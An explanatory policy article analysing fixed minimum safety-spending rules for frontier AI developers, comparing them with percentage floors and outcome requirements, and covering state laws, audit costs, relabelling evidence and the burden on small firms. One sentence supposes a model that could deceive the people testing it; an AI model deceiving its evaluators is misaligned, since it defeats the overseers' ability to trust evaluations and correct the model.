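# Fixed minimum safety spending for AI developers and who bears its cost

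## What a fixed minimum is and where AI rules contain one

Companies that train the most capable AI models divide their research money between making the models more capable and making them safe. Safety work includes testing for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. It also includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does) from theft, and researching how to keep AI systems under human control. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own finances will probably do less of this work than the public would want. One remedy is a minimum, a rule that a developer must put at least a certain amount into safety.

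A *fixed minimum*, the simplest version, requires the same quantity from every covered developer, meaning every developer the rule applies to. A law that required each of them to spend $20 million a year on safety research would set a fixed minimum. A company with a yearly research and development budget of $100 million would have to spend $20 million, and so would a company with a budget of $10 billion.

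A *percentage floor* requires a developer to devote at least a set share of its budget, computing time or staff to safety. If the floor were one third of the budget, the smaller company would have to spend about $33 million and the larger one about $3.3 billion.

An *outcome requirement* obliges the developer to reach a safety result but does not set how much effort it must make. For example, the developer might have to demonstrate before release that a model cannot guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. A developer that can show this after spending $1 million meets the requirement, while one that has spent $1 billion and still cannot show it does not.

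Let B be a developer's yearly research and development budget and S the amount it spends on safety. A fixed minimum is the condition S ≥ F, with the same F for every developer. A percentage floor is the condition S ≥ p × B, with the same p for every developer. An outcome requirement is a condition on the model's risk and does not involve S. A weakness of both spending conditions is that a developer can meet them with money badly spent.

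### Dollars, computing hours, staff and set tasks

F need not be money. A rule could reserve computing time for safety experiments, say 10 million hours a year on AI chips, so that they don't have to compete with training runs for the same machines. Or it could require a number of people, say 50 full-time safety researchers. If a chip-hour costs $2 and a researcher costs $400,000 a year with overheads, each rule costs $20 million, the same as the dollar rule. They would not stay equal for long, since chip prices and salaries change separately and newer chips do more computation per hour.

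The remaining form is a fixed task, such as a yearly audit, a published safety plan, or a report before each release. It acts as a spending rule even though the law names no sum, because the developer has to pay for the work. If the cheapest audit the regulator would accept costs *a* dollars, no covered developer can comply for less than *a*, whatever its size. The legislature has in effect set a minimum of *a* dollars, and the amount depends on auditors' prices and the regulator's strictness.

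Part of the cost grows with the developer. An auditor has more to read at a company with six models than at a company with one, and a report due at every release costs more for a company that releases often. A rough formula is C = a + b × n, where C is the total cost of the task, *a* is the part that stays the same for every developer, n is the number of models or releases, and b is the extra cost of each. Only *a* is a fixed minimum in the strict sense. Its size relative to b × n has to be measured, and this can't be done for the first compulsory audits of frontier developers, due in Illinois from 2028, until their costs are known.

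### The best-known spending proposals are percentages

In October 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened scientists from China, the US, the UK, Canada and Europe at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In a joint statement, the scientists urged leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

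The same fraction came up again in May 2024, when 25 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the late Daniel Kahneman, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Gillian Hadfield called on technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Hadfield objected that AI labs spend far less on safety than on making systems more capable. A minimum set as a share of the budget addresses that imbalance directly, whereas a flat sum would barely change it at the largest labs.

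Both appeals are addressed to companies and funders. Neither group thought the money would be enough, and both also wanted governments to impose other kinds of obligations. The Ditchley scientists listed measures for domestic regulation, but they kept the one-third figure separate, as a commitment for developers to make. Their list includes independent third-party audits of frontier developers, which are a set task. It also includes an outcome requirement that developers demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross defined red lines. The *Science* paper calls for governments to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, long familiar in aviation, that put the burden of demonstrating safety on the developer.

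### No dollar minimum in the main AI laws

The main duties in current frontier AI law do not include a dollar minimum for safety research. The widest comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers nine frameworks up to June 2026: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine share four obligations, none of which concerns spending: developers must write a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures against those risks, and publish the framework.

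The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which goes further than its counterparts in California and New York, also has no spending requirement. Illinois charges large developers a fee, as New York does, but the Illinois fee covers the state's cost of administering the act. A dollar minimum could still exist elsewhere, because these nine frameworks are a small part of the world's law.

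### The set tasks in California, New York and Illinois

What the three states have enacted is a collection of set tasks. The heavier ones fall on *large frontier developers*, a class that the laws define by training compute and revenue (more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million a year). The main duties, as Latham & Watkins set them out in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are these:

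| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
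| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

In California, large developers must also send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A State Assembly committee analysis written before final passage called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

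The framework is central to all three laws, and the Illinois text shows how much work it involves. A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is broadly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

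All of that takes staff time, and much of that time does not depend on the developer's size. But the act leaves the amount of safety work behind the documents almost entirely open. It requires a developer to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic, but does not specify a number of tests, an amount of computing time or a team size. As far as the text goes, a company with five safety researchers and a good law firm can comply, just as one with 200 researchers can. A developer must follow its own framework or risk a civil penalty, so a cautious developer has some reason to promise little.

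Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its most demanding task is a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as unique to Illinois. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary.

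The act also specifies no fee, number of hours or list of tests for the auditor to run. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which leaves much for a profession that has only begun to form to decide. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool of qualified auditors in the short term, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. This shortage would tend to raise the price of even the most basic audit.

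The auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements, and the main requirement is a framework that the developer wrote, so the less the framework demands, the less the auditor has to check. The fine for skipping the audit is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an acceptable audit costs more than that, the fine alone will not make it worth buying.

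Legislators elsewhere have been less willing to impose this task. CSIS found that New York's bill originally contained a third-party obligation but lost it after fierce opposition. California's bill gained one in July 2025, but it was removed before the final text. In Illinois, by contrast, the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois rule may have effects beyond the state because developers of frontier models operate nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* treats the three statutes together as a de facto national standard.

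### The White House accord

The closest thing to a fixed minimum at the federal level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). An internal team then checks that those controls operate, an independent outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees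 the whole arrangement.

The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to the White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

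Each signatory, whatever its size, thus takes on one team, one auditor and one committee. The accord doesn't specify how big the team is, how long the auditor stays or what the standards contain, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It goes further than Illinois in one respect, because its auditor is to judge whether the safety controls work, which is closer to an outcome requirement than a check on compliance with a published framework is. But the commitment has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the text as deliberately light-touch, with only a vague reference to future laws.

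### Three effects of a uniform amount

A uniform amount is a greater burden on developers with smaller budgets, whether the law states the amount or auditors' fees determine it. The *relative burden* of an obligation is its cost divided by the developer's yearly research and development budget. Under the $20 million rule, the relative burden is 20% for the company with a $100 million budget and 0.2% for the company with a $10 billion budget.

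The same $20 million can also act as an entry barrier, a cost that keeps new firms out of the market and so protects the developers already in it. A fixed minimum also becomes less demanding as budgets grow. If the larger company's budget grows to $100 billion while the minimum stays the same, the minimum falls to 0.02% of that budget. A rule meant to secure a serious safety effort would then require almost nothing of the developer with the most powerful models.

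## Why a fixed amount is easier to check

The main argument for a uniform amount, despite these effects, is that an auditor needs less information to check it. Under the $20 million rule, the auditor only has to find $20 million of genuine safety spending. Under a percentage floor, the auditor also has to establish the developer's total research and development budget, which the developer has an incentive to understate.

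### What the auditor has to establish

To check a fixed minimum, the auditor starts from the developer's own list of safety spending for the year. For each item, the auditor checks that the developer spent the money, spent it in the right year, hasn't listed the same cost twice, and used it for work that fits the rule's definition of safety. Then the auditor adds up the items that pass. If the minimum is $20 million and the first $20 million of a $35 million list passes, the auditor can ignore the rest, so it makes sense to begin with the items least open to dispute.

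To verify that S ≥ F, an auditor needs only a lower bound on S. To verify a percentage floor, S ≥ p × B, the auditor also needs an upper bound on B. The upper bound is harder to get because the auditor must be satisfied that no cost is missing. An auditor can catch a false entry by asking for its invoice, but a cost that the developer left out has no entry to check. Financial auditors test separately for false entries and omissions, under the names occurrence and completeness.

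A ratio also combines the errors in both of its numbers. Suppose an auditor knows S to within 5% and B to within 10%, and the measured share is exactly 5%. The true share could be between 4.3% and 5.8%. If S has the same 5% uncertainty under a fixed minimum, a developer that reports $22 million has spent at least $20.9 million and has met the minimum.

Much of the uncertainty about B comes from deciding what counts as part of the developer. A developer may belong to a larger group whose other companies supply it with engineers, data and chips. It may run experiments on a cluster that also serves customers, or share the cost of a project with a university or another firm. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. Three of them, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, belong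 to larger groups. Epoch AI warns that the computing power a developer uses differs from what it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs.

### One developer, four budgets

At a budget of $400 million, a 5% floor and a $20 million minimum require the same spending, so a developer near that size gives a fair comparison. Suppose a developer's own accounts show $440 million of research and development, including $24 million of safety work. It also uses $60 million worth of time on its parent company's cluster without being billed. About $2 million of that time goes to safety experiments. A partner firm pays $40 million towards a joint research project that the developer leads.

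| What the budget includes | Budget | Safety spending | Share | 5% floor | $20 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own accounts | $440 million | $24 million | 5.5% | Met | Met |
| Plus the parent's cluster, none of it credited to safety | $500 million | $24 million | 4.8% | Missed | Met |
| Plus the parent's cluster, $2 million of it credited to safety | $500 million | $26 million | 5.2% | Met | Met |
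| Plus the partner's money as well | $540 million | $26 million | 4.8% | Missed | Met |

Nobody has falsified anything in this example, and each of the four budgets is defensible. A regulator could settle the matter in advance with a detailed definition, but every clause would add something to verify.

The same problem arises when the floor is a share of computing time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow AI development by limiting the computing that companies use to make models more capable. They give an invented disclosure in which 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and the rest to customers or idle machines. If the "other research" is all safety work, this company misses a 5% floor on total computing but passes a 5% floor on research computing, because 4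 out of 68 is 5.9%. If the misuse classifiers also count as safety, it passes the floor on total computing too, with 8%.

### Loopholes in cost accounting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the most practical guide to such disputes. It addresses laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of computing, where a developer benefits from reporting low figures. A developer under a percentage floor likewise benefits from reporting a small B, so the loopholes the paper describes apply here too.

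The loophole that most worries Casper and colleagues involves distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A developer can count the cheap final training run and leave out the cost of the teacher. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the computing spent on DeepSeek-R1, which helped to teach it. If a regulator applied a 5% floor to that figure, the developer would have to spend $300,000 on safety. They propose counting everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned training branches. They note that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leave the distillation loophole open.

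Another trick is to divide a project among several legal entities, so Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. They would let developers leave out the cost of free, openly available models and data, except for anything the developer itself released shortly before, for instance within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count it as free. Developers would itemise all of this in a report and justify every estimate and exemption.

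With a fixed minimum, most of this is unnecessary because B does not appear in the condition. The developer also does not have to hand over a complete account of its research. Casper and colleagues list regulatory burden and leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of rigorous accounting, and both would be smaller if the auditor saw only the safety projects.

### Payments, computing time, staff and tasks

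How much easier the checking becomes depends on the form of the minimum.

| Form of the minimum | What the auditor inspects | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to outsiders | Contracts, invoices and bank records | Pay an affiliate, or a supplier that returns the money in another way |
| Internal computing time | Job logs and the price per chip-hour | Charge its own safety team a high price |
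| Headcount | Payroll, job descriptions and time records | Give safety titles to people who do other work |
| Completed tasks | The finished report, plan or audit | Do as little as the regulator will accept |

A completed task is the easiest to confirm. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety plan, and in Illinois the state will be able to see whether an audit report exists. Payments to outside suppliers are the next easiest to confirm because the supplier keeps its own record of the sale, though the auditor still has to check who owns the supplier. Casper and colleagues observe that when a developer buys services from an external provider, the computing behind them may be unknown but the costs are "unambiguous and auditable".

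The number of safety staff is hard to check. A payroll shows that 50 people work at the company, but the company chooses their job titles, and many engineers divide their week between safety and other projects. One Chinese tax break requires firms to employ set shares of graduates and research workers, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that the tax authorities find the make-up of a workforce hard to verify.

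Internal computing time is the hardest expense to check when the rule states it in dollars. If a developer charges its safety team $4 a chip-hour, the price an outside customer might pay, instead of $2, it can report $20 million in safety spending with half as many chip-hours. No money leaves the company in either case. A regulator could require developers to use a set market price, or write the rule in chip-hours and publish conversion rates between types of chip.

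Anthropic has called computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is plausible for total computing, because chips are physical objects and their operators log what runs on them, but less so for the purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every workload with its owner, chip type, code and data, convert all chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. An outside auditor would then verify the result. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing, the error is larger than a 5% safety floor. With a fixed number of hours, the auditor could check only the jobs that the developer claims as safety work, though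 each would still need a close look.

Computing time is also an incomplete measure of effort. Anthropic published how it split its computing for one week in July 2026, but warned that safety's share does not represent its total safety effort because safety research usually needs far less computing than frontier training (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). A developer whose safety team mostly reads and writes would do much worse under a rule based on computing time than under one based on salaries.

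### Someone still has to define safety work

Under a fixed minimum, people no longer need to argue about B, but they can still argue about S. Some work is clearly safety work, and Casper and colleagues give three examples: filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. But a lot of other work can help both safety and sales. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it less dangerous, and certainly makes it easier to sell.

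The amounts at stake can be large. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If an overhead of that size applied to all of a developer's computing, monitoring would take up a sixth of the total (20 out of 120). If a regulator counted monitoring as safety spending, the developer would meet a 5% computing floor even if its researchers ran no safety experiments.

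Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between capabilities and safety work is too fuzzy to classify every project perfectly. They propose treating doubtful cases as capabilities work, and they want a definition that would hold up even if companies redescribed their projects to escape it. Under a safety minimum, their approach would exclude work that advances both safety and capabilities. This would make abuse harder, but a developer would get no credit for making its main product less dangerous. Casper and colleagues, who exempt purely risk-reducing work from their cost counts, would require an auditable justification for each exemption to guard against "safetywashing", which means presenting capabilities work as safety work.

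If a developer's genuine safety spending R is below the fixed floor F, it needs to relabel F − R of other spending to pass. With a floor of $20 million and R at $15 million, it can comply by plausibly relabelling $5 million of other work as safety. With R at $25 million, it has nothing to gain from relabelling. Under a percentage floor, the gap is p × B − R, which grows with the budget B.

### Relabelled research in China

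Chen and colleagues measured how firms respond to a threshold of this kind in China's InnoCom programme, which lets qualifying high-tech firms pay corporate income tax at 15%, against a standard rate of 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm must spend a set share of its sales on research and development. The share was 5% for every firm until 2008, when the government changed it to 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Although the threshold is a ratio, a firm that knows its sales can calculate the exact amount it needs. A large firm with sales of 300 million yuan must report 9 million yuan of research spending or lose the tax cut.

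The economists used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered at exactly the threshold for their size class, and their other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the same points. Among large firms, these expenses fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending the programme required. Chinese accounting rules treat research as a subcategory of administrative expenses, so a firm can easily move a salary or a travel bill from one heading to the other.

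Some of the fall could reflect a real shift of money into research, or better bookkeeping. The economists therefore repeated their estimates assuming that a quarter of the fall was real. The results barely changed, except that the estimated cost of relabelling was slightly higher.

Chen and colleagues fitted a model to the large firms and estimate that relabelling accounted for an average of 24.2% of a firm's reported research spending, ranging from 4.3% for the firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for the firm at the ninetieth. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed 30% of the growth in reported research spending to relabelling. But the programme also led to new research, with a median increase in real research spending of 16.4% among firms that responded to it.

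At the same average rate, a developer that reported $20 million of safety spending would have spent about $15 million on actual safety work. The rate for AI could be higher, because accountants have had decades to agree on what counts as research and development, and AI safety has no comparable standard. It could also be lower, because a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, and Chen and colleagues conclude that concentrating audits on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly.

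One of their results counts against the case for a fixed minimum. They looked for signs that firms understated their sales, the denominator of the ratio, and found none. They suggest that this is because the tax authority holds invoices from each firm's business partners, and because managers don't want to report low sales when their superiors judge them by sales. So a percentage rule can work if outsiders record the denominator. A floor set as a share of an AI developer's revenue would be easier to check than one set as a share of its research budget, which consists largely of the company's own allocations.

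### What a pass leaves unknown

Even if a developer's accounts are honest, passing the check doesn't show that it spent the money well. A developer that repeated last year's tests on a new model could pass, and so could one that discovered its model could deceive the people testing it and learned how to prevent that.

A pass also doesn't show how far a developer exceeded the minimum. The auditor can stop counting at $20 million, so a developer that spent exactly that much gets the same result as one that spent $400 million. Auditing a percentage floor is slower and more open to dispute, but the regulator learns roughly how large the budget is and what share went to safety. To learn as much under a fixed minimum, the regulator would have to require developers to report their total spending as well, and someone would have to check those reports.

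## How the burden falls on developers of different sizes

The relative burden of a fixed minimum is r = F ÷ B, where F is the required amount and B is the yearly budget. A company with ten times the budget of another therefore bears a tenth of the relative burden. Economists call such a charge *regressive* because it takes a larger share from those who have less.

The table applies a minimum of $20 million a year to three developers. The last column shows how long each developer takes to spend $20 million on research and development.

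| Developer | Yearly budget | Relative burden | Time to spend $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $200 million | 10% | Five weeks |
| Medium | $2 billion | 1% | Less than four days |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% | About nine hours |

The formula treats the whole $20 million as a cost of the rule, but most developers would spend something on safety anyway. If a developer would voluntarily spend a share s of its budget B, the rule makes it spend an extra F − s × B, or nothing if that number is negative. If s is 5% for all three developers, the small one already spends $10 million and must spend another $10 million, which is 5% of its budget. The other two already spend $100 million and $1 billion, so they only have to prove it. Under these assumptions, the rule requires no extra safety spending from any developer with a budget above F ÷ s, or $400 million.

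The extra burden is therefore lower than r but also more uneven. A small company that already spends an unusually large share of its budget on safety could avoid it too. For example, a company that spends 10% of a $200 million budget on safety already meets the minimum.

### What real developers spend

The best figures for B date from 2026, when Anthropic's accounts became public and OpenAI's leaked. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, appeared on 26 October. The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year, or $19.5 billion at a yearly rate.

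Other figures from the filing are consistent with that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so operating costs were about $17 billion, 57% of it for research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the computing bill went to research and less than a third to serving customers. The yearly rate is probably too low for 2026 as a whole, because Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

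Anthropic's research budget for 2025 can only be given as a range. It can't have exceeded the company's operating expenses, which were $12.65 billion according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). For the lower end, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research, not counting salaries.

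OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron writes that the Financial Times verified them independently.

There is no comparable figure for OpenAI's 2026 research budget, but a rough estimate is $45 billion. The company is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It also expects revenue of about $35 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Together these imply spending of about $80 billion. Research was 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, and the same share of $80 billion is about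 $45 billion, which matches the cash burn only by coincidence. The estimate could be well off, partly because cash spending can include equipment that the accounts charge to later years.

Comparable figures for small developers are scarcer. One comes from Anthropic in 2023, when it was smaller. You puts the company's computing and infrastructure spending that year at $433 million, which includes the cost of serving customers but not research salaries.

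| Developer and year | Budget figure | Kind of figure | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | Computing and infrastructure only, a stand-in for the research budget | 4.6% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7.81 billion | Research budget, from leaked audited accounts | 0.26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion to $12.65 billion | Lower end estimated, upper end includes all operating expenses | 0.16% to 0.49% |
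| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion | Research budget, from leaked audited accounts | 0.10% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $19.5 billion | Estimate: reported first-half research budget, doubled | 0.10% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $45 billion | Rough estimate from cash burn and revenue | 0.04% |

The large developer in the running example is thus about the size of OpenAI in 2025. Errors in these estimates hardly affect the conclusion for the biggest companies. If OpenAI's research budget for 2026 were only half the estimate, $20 million would still be less than 0.1% of it. They matter much more for a company like Anthropic in 2023, whose burden was 6.7% if its research budget was $300 million and 3.3% if it was $600 million.

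The Anthropic filing also weakens one argument for a fixed minimum, which is that outsiders have trouble establishing B. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish detailed accounts. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did so when they listed in January 2026, as Epoch AI notes. A regulator could start from those accounts, although it would still have to decide how to treat joint projects and a parent company's chips. It would have no such accounts for a private company.

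### Costs that grow with the developer

The earlier formula for the cost of set tasks, a + b × n, leaves out costs that grow with a developer's computing. With a term for them, it becomes

C = a + b × n + m × K

where K is the developer's spending on computing and m is the testing and monitoring cost for each dollar of it. Dividing by B gives the relative burden of each part.

The first part, *a*, pays for things a developer needs only one of, such as a safety framework, a registration with the state, and a legal team that knows the rules. Illinois requires every large frontier developer's framework to cover the same ten topics. This part is fully regressive, because doubling B halves *a* ÷ B.

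The second part, b × n, covers the report and evaluations for each of the n new models. A developer with 100 times the budget of another rarely releases 100 times as many models, so this part is usually regressive too, though less so than the first. The burden can be severe for a small company that releases often. If the report and evaluations cost $1 million per model, a developer with a $200 million budget that releases ten models a year spends 5% of its budget on this part.

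The third part grows with the scale and use of the models. Testing a model means running it many times, and each run of a larger model generally costs more. Monitoring costs grow with the number of conversations checked. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, has a 20% overhead, so its dollar cost rises with the amount of computing it applies to.

If computing takes about the same share of the budget at developers of every size, the third part isn't regressive. The two companies with public figures have similar shares. Computing and infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, by Almazora's figures. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development that year, or 55% of its research budget, and Zitron believes that most of this paid for training models. But both companies are very large, and a small laboratory could spend a different share on computing.

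As a hypothetical example of how the three parts combine, suppose *a* is $4 million and *b* is $1 million. Each developer spends half its budget on computing, and testing and monitoring cost 2% of that amount. The small developer releases one model a year, the medium developer three, and the large developer ten.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, lawyers, registration | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
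| Reports and evaluations for each model | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Testing compute and monitoring | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total | $7 million | $27 million | $214 million |
| Relative burden | 3.5% | 1.35% | 1.07% |

The small developer's relative burden is a little over three times the large developer's, whereas under a fixed minimum of $7 million it would be 100 times as large. So a legislator who wants to protect small developers should look mainly at *a*. A requirement to monitor every conversation may cost far more in total than a requirement to write a framework, yet burden a small company less.

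### What the published cost estimates measure

Applying this formula to a real law requires prices, and the published ones are poor. One widely repeated estimate says the European Union's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. Marino and Lane (2026) write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that compliance could account for "up to 17%" of the total expense of an AI system, a figure they take from a 2021 work by Laurer and colleagues. A commentary published by Fortune cites "industry estimates" of approximately 17%, without giving a source or including the words "up to".

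Marino and Lane give the 17% as a maximum, not an average. It is a share of the cost of one AI system, so it is not the relative burden F ÷ B. If a company builds ten equally expensive systems and the Act's costly duties cover only one, it would spend at most 1.7% of its total system costs on compliance. The estimate also dates from 2021, when the European Commission first proposed the Act. It therefore excludes the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that the EU added before adopting the law in 2024.

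A flat 17% compliance cost also cannot show that small developers suffer more, since it would take the same share of a cheap system's cost as of an expensive one's. The Fortune commentary itself objects that such figures treat compliance as a cost that scales with company size.

Marino and Lane mention a second estimate, from a 2024 work by Koh and colleagues, of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. The two estimates are equal for a system that costs about €2.4 million. For a system that costs €100 million, 17% is €17 million, while €400,000 is 0.4% of the system's cost. For one that costs €500,000, 17% is €85,000, while €400,000 is 80%. Anyone who applies either estimate to a frontier model has to assume that the expense is fixed or that it is proportional to the system's cost, and the result depends largely on which they assume.

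One of the Fortune commentary's two examples from small companies is PerceptIn, an autonomous driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project, over twice its research and development costs. It later went out of business. The case shows that a small company can badly underestimate its compliance costs. But it is a single company in an industry with its own safety rules, and the commentary gives no evidence that compliance costs caused the closure. PerceptIn also paid these costs for each deployment, so they are of the b × n kind rather than a single fixed charge.

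The second example, which the commentary credits to researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, is a startup whose operating margin falls from 13% of revenue to −7% when its fixed compliance costs rise by 200%. Tripling compliance costs removes 20 percentage points only if those costs were already 10% of revenue, which is a very heavy starting burden. If the startup had spent 1% of its revenue on compliance, its margin would have fallen only to 11%.

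None of these numbers is the price of a frontier evaluation or audit. Until developers or auditors disclose some prices, the burden can only be calculated for assumed ones. A $1 million audit would take 0.5% of the small developer's budget, and a $5 million audit would take 2.5%. For the large developer, an audit would have to cost $200 million to take even 1%. The uncertainty about prices therefore matters mainly for judging the effect on small developers, many of which are exempt from the audit in Illinois under its revenue test.

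There is also a dispute about whether compliance costs are a pure loss. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and because companies report that governance frameworks streamline their development. Abiri acknowledges that much of this research concerns environmental regulation, and cites a review of it that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

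If a developer gains G from the rule, its net relative burden is (F − G) ÷ B. This gain may not help small developers much. A gain worth 0.1% of each developer's budget would offset the large developer's entire $20 million cost, but would reduce the small developer's burden only from 10% to 9.9%. The small developer would need a gain worth 10% of its budget to offset the full cost.

### The peak at 500 employees

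Better evidence on compliance costs comes from the US economy as a whole. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures the share of a firm's wages that goes to following government rules. It combines data on the occupations at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with information on the tasks each occupation involves.

For example, a firm might pay $10 million a year in wages, including $100,000 to a full-time compliance officer and $500,000 to accountants who spend a fifth of their time on compliance. Its compliance wages would be $100,000 + $100,000 = $200,000, or 2% of its total wages.

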